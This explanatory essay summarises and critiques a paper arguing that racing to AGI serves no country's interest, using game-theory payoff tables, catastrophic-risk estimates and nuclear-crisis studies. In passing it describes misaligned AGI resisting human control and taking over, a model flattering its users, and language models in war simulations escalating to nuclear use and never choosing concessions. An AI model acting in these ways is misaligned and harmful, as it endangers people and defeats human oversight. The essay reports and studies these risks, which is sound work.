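# Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing to AGI

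## What view does the paper argue against, and why can racing look rational?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not serve any country's interests, even the likely winner's. They hold that racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would harm the winner along with everyone else, and that the benefits of winning are less certain than enthusiasts suppose. They recommend that governments pursue international cooperation instead. They define AGI as AI that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature, and that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods.

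Leonard Dung, who works at the Institute of Philosophy II of Ruhr University Bochum, had the initial idea for the paper. He and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum then developed it and wrote the paper in equal part. They posted it as a preprint in July 2025 and asked readers on the title page to cite the published version once one exists. It was apparently still unpublished fifteen months later, when Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) listed it as such in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

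### The view and its supporters

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the view they argue against AGI Racing. On this view, some major actor, most often the US government, should race to AGI because it is in that actor's own interest. By their definition, an actor races when its main motive in what it does about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) is to speed up its own AI development and reach AGI before others. A country that spends heavily on AI because it wants better hospitals is therefore not racing, even if it develops AI quickly.

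The prize is a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The goal need not be AGI, since any AI powerful enough to confer a DSA would do. Without a DSA to win, however, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count the contest as a race, because a race needs a finish line. GDP growth has no finish line, for example, so countries cannot race for it. Losing is also much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate everyone else and the losers may still catch up.

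Unless there is an overwhelming reason to do otherwise, the actor should therefore avoid slowing its own frontier development, whether through regulation or voluntary restraint, and should try to slow its rivals' development.

People in both government and industry have expressed versions of this view. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China do. OpenAI has also cited the race when arguing against particular rules,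 such as those on the use of copyrighted material. AI companies have commercial reasons to talk this way, so the Commission's recommendation is better evidence that people in government take the view seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Leopold Aschenbrenner for the essence of the position. He is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

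In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg states both priorities almost word for word, calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He warns that delaying American model releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk, and he wants to keep the export controls on chips that have slowed foreign labs. He writes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger national security problem than any specific issue that comes up in developing it. His reasons fit the definition less well than his policies do. He describes an industry in which competitors absorb each other's innovations within months and even a two-month lead is very valuable, which sounds more like permanent commercial competition than a race with an end point. He considers that a self-improving system might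 come to outweigh everyone else's AI combined, but he treats this as a danger to prevent rather than a goal.

Amodei has changed his position. In September 2026 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that the AI industry must slow down. In it he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. As Bauschard (2026) summarises the essay in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. This position relaxes the first priority and keeps the second. It probably no longer counts as AGI Racing under the definition above, though it is based on the same fear that drives the racers.

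### Four assumptions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions underneath the view.

1. AGI, or something about as powerful, is technically feasible soon. If it lay far in the future, few people would see a need to hurry. The company heads they quote gave short dates: Amodei thought AI agents smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away.
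2. Controlling AGI while competitors do not have it gives a DSA. AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together could greatly speed up economic and technological progress and improve a government's decisions. Economic and technological superiority then turns into military superiority.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets the DSA. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to make its rule worldwide and lasting, with no free elections and total control of the population. Even a rival with milder plans would be a grave threat once it had that much power.
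4. Some other actor is already racing, or probably will. Without a rival there is no urgency.

Politicians voice the third assumption more readily than the others. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four claims in the first stage of their argument, on the dangers of racing, because they want to show that racing looks bad even if the racers' view of the world is right. Later they dispute the claims that AGI would deliver a DSA and that other countries are racing or bound to race. They never dispute that AGI may come soon or that it matters a great deal who holds a DSA. Readers who think AGI is many decades away may find the debate premature, but they have no reason to race either.

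This case for racing rests on national self-interest. A moral case would also need the premise that the world as a whole does much better if this particular country wins. One might argue, for instance, that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse a DSA because they would either leave other states mostly alone or spread liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the self-interested case because it assumes less, and they add that the same arguments undermine the moral one. That seems right about the harms of racing, since the catastrophes they have in mind would also affect other countries. It is less clear about the benefits. Someone who thinks permanent world tyranny would be about as bad as human extinction might accept a great deal of risk to their own country to prevent it. Showing that racing is not in that country's interest would not settle the matter for them.

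### Three arguments for speed

Many proponents of racing grant that AGI could be dangerous. A wrongly designed system might resist human control and seek power, which could permanently disempower humanity or drive it extinct. Leading AI companies favour solving the alignment problem first and then building only aligned systems. Roughly, a system is aligned if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend, so an aligned system can still do terrible things if its users intend them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out three arguments that make the case for racing stronger than the bare assumptions do.

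The simplest reason to race is to get the benefits of AGI sooner. If AGI is aligned and in good hands, the same capacities that would make it a source of power could also raise economic growth enormously, cure diseases, counteract ageing and improve private and public decisions. If those benefits are coming, it is better, all else being equal, to have them earlier, especially for people who would otherwise die of a disease that AGI could cure.

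Another claim is that alignment research depends on frontier models. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker ones will carry over to systems with human-level or superhuman abilities. They may also need powerful systems to help do the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and use it to align stronger systems, though the company disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and the plan may be obsolete. Google DeepMind has also stressed that future AI could improve human oversight of AI or even replace the need for it. If alignment research advances this way, slowing AI also slows safety work, and extra years spent with weak systems help little. This shrinks the apparent downside of speed, which removes a reason for going slowly but doesn't give anyone a positive reason to race.

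In a related argument, Aschenbrenner does give a positive reason. He writes that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it when safety requires, for example by putting extra work into alignment at the most dangerous stage. Rendall and colleagues point out that this assumes a lot, including that Washington would regard safety as an important goal once it was ahead. Still, the argument naturally appeals to anyone who trusts their own side more than the other, and Amodei relies on the same idea when he proposes slowing down by no more than the size of the lead.

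The last of the three arguments is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a loop are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. Expecting an explosion makes two of the assumptions more believable, that AGI will arrive soon and that a DSA is achievable. It supports the second because a modest lead at the start of the loop could become a huge one by the end. Someone who expects this would think the race will be decided at about the time AI can substantially accelerate AI research.

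### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

Even people who want everyone to stop often conclude that their own country cannot. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Dung co-wrote, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main objection to a moratorium on superintelligence, because both states might be better off under a mutual halt but each has an incentive to break it. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to a superintelligence roadmap backed by more than $53 billion from the Chinese company Alibaba and concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

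The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model for situations like this in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, which here means not racing, or to defect, which means racing. Each player's result depends on both choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the situation as a believer in AGI Racing sees it. Higher numbers are better outcomes for the player who receives them.

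| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's model, a player gets 3 if neither player races (N), 4 if only that player races (unilateral racing, or UR), 0 if only the other races (unilateral not-racing, or UN), and 2 if both race (R).

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, because being the only one to race brings the DSA. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back, since B will dominate it, and 2 by racing, since it at least has a chance. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so B reasons the same way. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have had 3 if neither had raced.

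An agreement to hold back does not help much, because each player can still go from 3 to 4 by cheating, and each knows that the other's cheating would take it from 3 to 0. Even a player certain that the other would keep its word would do better by breaking its own.

The full ordering is UR > N > R > UN. Racing is dominant because UR is greater than N and R is greater than UN. The remaining comparison, N greater than R, makes the outcome regrettable, and it is included because the proponents themselves admit that a race has downsides. Someone who thought a race was harmless, or good for everybody because the benefits arrive sooner, could drop that comparison, and racing would still be the dominant choice.

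Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to put little weight on the payoff numbers beyond their order. Replacing 4, 3, 2 and 0 with 100, 3, 2 and minus 1,000 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma with the same dominant strategy. A dominance argument depends only on the order, because a player who should race whatever the rival does need not know how likely the rival is to race or how much is at stake in each case. If racing is best in only one case, the choice depends on how likely the rival is to race and on the size of the gaps between the payoffs, which an ordering doesn't give. This matters because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go on to revise the payoffs until racing is no longer dominant.

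## Why would racing be dangerous even for the winner?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower each side's payoff from 2 to 1 in the outcome where both race. They argue that a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, leaves societies too little time to respond, and weakens the safety research that racers count on. All of this depends on the premise that an actor in a hurry gives up some safety for speed.

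### Does competition cost safety?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this premise mathematically in their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on precautions. The danger of a disaster can rise when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It can also rise when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows a rival is close also knows that it could lose by being cautious.

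AI companies provide some evidence of this. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate the effects of speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a set of essays. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do so. He adds that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Better testing procedures explain part of the change. If they explained all of it, Brundage argues, companies would be catching more problems before release, but OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. These companies sell consumer products, so their behavior is only suggestive of what states would do.

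A newer economic model qualifies the premise. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk, much as in the 2016 model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources can make the outcome safer because each firm can invest more in both safety and speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work. Above that number, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Firms in such a crowded market race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a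 catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway.

It isn't clear which case fits the contest between the United States and China, which involves two main governments but many companies. A government that concentrated its funding on one or two national projects might get AGI both sooner and more safely than many poorer companies would. The premise therefore applies better to rivalry than to speed itself, but that is still a problem for AGI Racing, which is a policy of rivalry.

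### Five risks, of which alignment removes one

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They list five such risks from AI.

1. Misaligned AGI takes over. Power and resources would help it towards almost any goal it might have.
2. Someone misuses aligned AGI. A person or group in control of obedient systems uses them to dominate the world for malevolent ends.
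3. A rival starts a preventive war. A state that expects to lose the race attacks before its opponent can gain a DSA.
4. Disruptions accumulate. Rapid advances weaken one social system after another until they break down together and cannot recover.
5. Humans gradually lose control. Each AI system does what its user wants, but competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions until human wishes no longer steer society.

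The winner faces all five dangers. Its own AGI might escape control, and its data centres are the obvious target of a preventive war. Misuse could threaten the winner too, since Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home.

Solving alignment would remove only the first risk on the list, although aligned AGI might help with the others. If each of the five risks had an independent 5% chance of occurring (an invented figure), the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77.4%, leaving a 22.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. Solving alignment completely would lower that only to about 18.5%.

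The example favours the argument by assuming the risks are equal. If misaligned takeover had a 20% chance and the others 2% each, the total would be about 26.2%, and solving alignment would cut it to about 7.8%. Someone who thinks misalignment is by far the biggest danger can therefore reasonably believe that solving alignment would remove most of the risk.

The total also depends on how independent the risks are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the risks rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. They add that some risks may be anti-correlated, in that learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic may make misuse more likely. This is presumably because AGI that reliably obeys is a better tool for a tyrant. If solving alignment raised the chance of misuse from 5% to 8% in the first example, the total would fall only from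 22.6% to about 21.1%. But a single reckless government might bring about several of these disasters, and if the risks tend to occur together, the total is less than 22.6%.

The danger continues after someone reaches AGI. A safe first AGI might be followed by a more powerful one that is unsafe, and a group that fails to seize the technology one year might succeed ten years later. The winner would still have to avoid these dangers, which limits how it can use AGI. However, some of the risk would exist even without a race, so the case against racing depends on how much risk the race adds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the added risk is substantial, but they don't quantify it.

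### Nuclear instability

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike, so that neither gains by attacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI could undermine deterrence, apart from preventive war.

Autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small drones, could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and the victim might eventually feel it had to threaten force to stop them. Fast enough weapons might also destroy an enemy's command systems or nuclear weapons before the enemy could respond.

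AI could also help to find missiles and submarines that rely on staying hidden to survive. A state that believed its rival could do this, rightly or wrongly, would have reason to keep its forces on high alert and to treat ambiguous signals as an attack. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable. Defenders can use decoys, move their weapons unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks, while the attacker cannot rehearse under real conditions. Even if he is right, leaders who fear such a strike could still be quick to fire.

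Finally, militaries may let AI make or shape decisions about war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Rendall and colleagues are not sure that all nuclear powers would hold to this. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch, and automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

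Even when humans make the decisions, AI may advise them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which language models played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

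Later experiments with stronger models had mixed results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Every model escalated to at least tactical nuclear use in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude, but a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 escalated to at least tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying if AI leaves leaders less time to decide, but only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

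Jensen and colleagues found more restraint when they put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time but nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate of nuclear choices in three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

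GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so much of the contrast probably comes from the difference between a long contest with an opponent and a single question. The percentages also count different things, games in one study and answers in the other. Neither study put human leaders through the same scenarios. The studies give good reason to be wary of AI advice in a nuclear crisis, but they are weaker evidence that a race to AGI would cause one, since armed forces can automate without racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum connect the race to such a crisis by arguing that it increases tension, speeds up military AI and leaves less time to negotiate limits.

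### Could speed make the world more stable?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that racing to AGI could reduce the risk of conflict. She thinks states blunder into conflict mainly because they are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period and leave fewer chances to miscalculate. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to forecast, for instance, how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to the economy.

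Kreps's argument depends on two assumptions that fit poorly with a race. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves plenty of time to save by moving faster. The racers expect it within a few years, so they have much less time to save. She also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing use and similar signs, but a race gives each side a reason to hide these. Kreps acknowledges that an open state may lose out to a secretive rival, and she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. She is therefore arguing for development that is both fast and open, and a state trying to dominate the others would have little interest in openness. Openness may also make development more dangerous, if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that teams take more risks when they know how close their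 rivals are.

### Laws and institutions need time

Most of the five risks call for political remedies as well as technical ones. Better machine learning alone will not keep AGI away from people who would misuse it, produce an agreement that removes the loser's reason to attack, or stop companies from handing power to AI one profitable step at a time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the necessary laws, treaties and changes in public institutions take time, especially in democracies, where good legislation needs wide debate. These remedies also need openness, but a race encourages secrecy because published ideas help competitors, and citizens cannot debate work they don't know about or hold anyone to account for it.

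Language models can already help people deliberate about politics, but they cannot speed up every social process. Going slowly gives the slower processes more time, which weakens the claim that it gains little because safety work has to wait for more powerful models.

It is less clear that governments would use the extra time. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. If they do, five quiet years might produce fewer useful laws than one year in which AI visibly alarms people, and a slower pace would matter most once people are alarmed.

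### What happens to safety research?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing undermines the technical research that racers may count on to keep AGI safe. They use a simple model from a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it can build and deploy safely. Its capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. Safety progress extends the range, and risk evaluation tracks both the range and the frontier. Capability restraint is the ability to stop, slow or steer development when the next step would be unsafe.

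Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave in which some surfaces are coated with toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to wait until the way is clear. He calls the model highly simplified, since real AI has many capabilities and safety is a matter of degree.

Much safety research aims to detect danger. Researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, forecast progress and audit systems for hidden goals. Their findings are less useful to a developer that cannot stop, although an alarming test result can still show engineers what to fix and might persuade a government to step in. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Methods for controlling AI that may be misaligned work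 only up to a certain level of capability, so they also depend on the developer being able to stop. Because a race makes stopping harder, it reduces the value of the research that was supposed to make racing safe.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research on each generation of AI. Suppose it doubles the pace of development, so that each generation is the newest for six months instead of twelve. A field of 100 safety researchers would then do 50 researcher-years of work on each generation instead of 100. This is a good reply to the claim that alignment research depends on frontier models, because even if researchers can learn only from the latest systems, they would have half as long with each one.

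The argument holds "all else being equal", but in a race governments would bring in more money and computing power. If they doubled the number of safety researchers, human or artificial, the total would return to 500. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to direct most labour towards capabilities instead. That is plausible, though in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues extra resources sometimes improve safety. Even doubling the safety workforce may not make up for halving the time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But if the easiest discoveries come early, half the time yields more than half the progress. So doubling the pace probably reduces safety work at each stage, but not necessarily by half. Carlsmith's more modest point, that time still matters even if AIs do all the alignment work, is hard to dispute.

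### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead by using it for safety work might make up for some of the time lost by racing. Suppose racing brings AGI in two years instead of four, but gives the United States a nine-month lead instead of a three-month one. The country would lose two years of earlier safety work and gain six months at the end.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to think this could be a good trade. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after full AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

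A lead makes the winner safer only if the winner pauses to work on safety. Carlsmith points out that the pause can last only as long as the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to start a preventive war as the United States nears superintelligence, though analysts disagree about how likely such a war is. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unbearable losses. Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that the Trump administration is interested in safety. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Such officials are unlikely to give up a lead for more testing.

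Bostrom also stresses that delay leads to more deaths, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have about 1,400 with it. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately gives people alive today a longer life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

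These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, but the choice between racing and restraint is mostly about when to launch. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, he finds that waiting is often worthwhile if the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years. About 170,000 people die each day, so around 62 million would die during a one-year delay, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would save more people now alive than it would lose if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis, and anyone who counts them has reason to wait much longer.

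## Would winning bring lasting dominance, and does mutual restraint then become rational?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would guarantee lasting supremacy, for which a government might accept these dangers. They therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone, and they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation. In the resulting game, restraint can be rational, but only for a country that is confident enough that its rival will also show restraint.

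### How large a lead does dominance take?

Proponents of racing seem to imagine a threshold level of AI that lets its owner dominate everyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may depend on the size of the lead instead. For example, AI at level 30 might defeat rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, the winner would have to get far ahead and stay there.

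Turning a lead in AI into military power also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of technologies such as electricity that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which better software does not manufacture by itself.

Nuclear weapons are probably the biggest obstacle to lasting dominance. Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a larger economy or army no longer makes invasion safe. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. An AGI power could overcome this obstacle only by destroying an opponent's whole arsenal or building a nearly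 perfect defence. Even perfect missile defence might not be enough, because a threatened state could smuggle small bombs into the other country or send them by sea.

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Crises between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

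This is a good argument that AGI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. It is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. He also makes an exception for AGI that could control people's minds. The winner might therefore gain a great deal without achieving a decisive strategic advantage.

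### How long would a lead last?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect a lead to shrink. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. A follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a better one.

A rival would close the gap faster by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and think a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise the companies to level 4. The thief would still need the skill to run and improve the stolen model. A state that could not catch up might sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

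Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of this as conclusive. AI might make companies much better at defending themselves, and a leader whose AI kept finding more efficient algorithms could extend its lead despite diminishing returns.

The gap between American and Chinese models is small, though it may soon grow. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). The state-owned China Daily reported that the figure had fallen to around 3% by October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Mozilla estimated that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions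 are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

These figures measure different things, and comparisons of public models miss anything companies haven't released. Still, a lead of four to nine months looks more like level 30 against level 29 than against level 15. But an intelligence explosion could quickly widen such a lead, and the crackdown on distillation suggests that leaders can do something to protect it.

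Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even an intelligence explosion might not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because a person or group would have to stay in control of the AI, and very fast progress makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to think that no one could gain such an advantage. A leader with a 30% chance of losing control would still have up to a 70% chance of gaining it.

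Doubts about dominance also weaken part of the case that racing is dangerous. If the winner cannot dominate its rivals, they have less reason to start a preventive war, and AGI is a less powerful tool for a would-be tyrant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a rival might attack because it wrongly expects to be dominated. They could also say that a DSA is likely enough to be dangerous but too uncertain to be worth racing for. That position is coherent, but it makes it harder to claim both that the danger is very large and that the prize is very small.

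### Testing the payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn these arguments into changes to the prisoner's dilemma they started with. The table gives one player's payoffs after each change.

| Outcome for A | After counting the risks | After doubting the DSA | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races (N) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only A races (UR) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
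| Only B races (UN) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the risks lowers R, the payoff to each side when both race, from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). An enforceable agreement becomes more valuable, since mutual restraint now leaves each side 2 points better off than mutual racing, instead of 1. Without such an agreement, neither side has a reason to hold back.

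Doubting that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) lowers UR from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant. But it is still weakly dominant, because it is never worse than restraint and is better if B races. If A's choice has no effect on B's, A should race even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that B will.

Cooperation is therefore the decisive factor. Raising N from 3 to 5 produces a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is best for both sides but each should hold back only if it is sufficiently confident that the other will. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. A country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

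Two countries that refrain from racing don't automatically get joint safety research or enforceable rules. Without these, N would presumably stay at 3, so it reaches 5 only if the countries cooperate effectively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such cooperation is possible but leave open how likely it is. They also cite deterrence as a reason for raising N, although a threat to sabotage anyone who races would more naturally lower UR.

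The catastrophic risks lower R but not UR, which is also odd, because a country racing alone can still build misaligned AGI or provoke an attack, even if it may have less need to cut corners than a country in a close contest. The country that holds back would suffer from the catastrophe too, which should lower UN. But doubts about dominance should raise UN, because losing is less bad if the winner cannot dominate the loser.

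Suppose the shared risks take 1 point from both UR and UN, while doubts about dominance take another point from UR and give 1 back to UN. The payoffs become N = 3, UR = 2, R = 1 and UN = 0, which is already a trust dilemma without any bonus for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion may therefore hold even if some of their steps toward it fail. It still depends on the size of the changes, since halving them would leave N and UR tied at 3 and make racing weakly dominant.

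### How much trust does restraint need?

If the payoffs in the final table are real utilities and not just a ranking, restraint has the higher average payoff for a country when the chance *p* that its rival also holds back is above 1/3. Restraint is worth 5*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.

Now suppose that being the only one to hold back is worth −10 instead of 0, perhaps because the rival would impose a permanent tyranny. Restraint is then worth 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), and it beats racing only if *p* is above 11/13, or about 85%. The order of the outcomes hasn't changed, so this is still a trust dilemma. In general, restraint pays when

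*p* > (R − UN) / [(R − UN) + (N − UR)].

Someone can therefore accept that the game is a trust dilemma and still reasonably favour racing if they trust the rival very little or greatly fear being left behind.

The payoffs could also be wrong in the other direction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If that lowered R to −1 in the final table, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

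Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. They consider the case unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. The table leaves out this influence, but it can matter a lot. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of holding back if A does, and a 10% chance if A races. Restraint is then worth 1.5 to A and racing 1.2, so A does better by holding back even though 30% is below the threshold of 1/3.

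Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and many leading models were open-weight. By September 2026, journalists were describing the United States and China as racing, as in the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). However, journalists use "race" more loosely than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do.

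### What other models find

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum asked for criticism when they announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, but nobody appears to have published a substantial reply. Other researchers have modelled the same problem independently, with mixed results.

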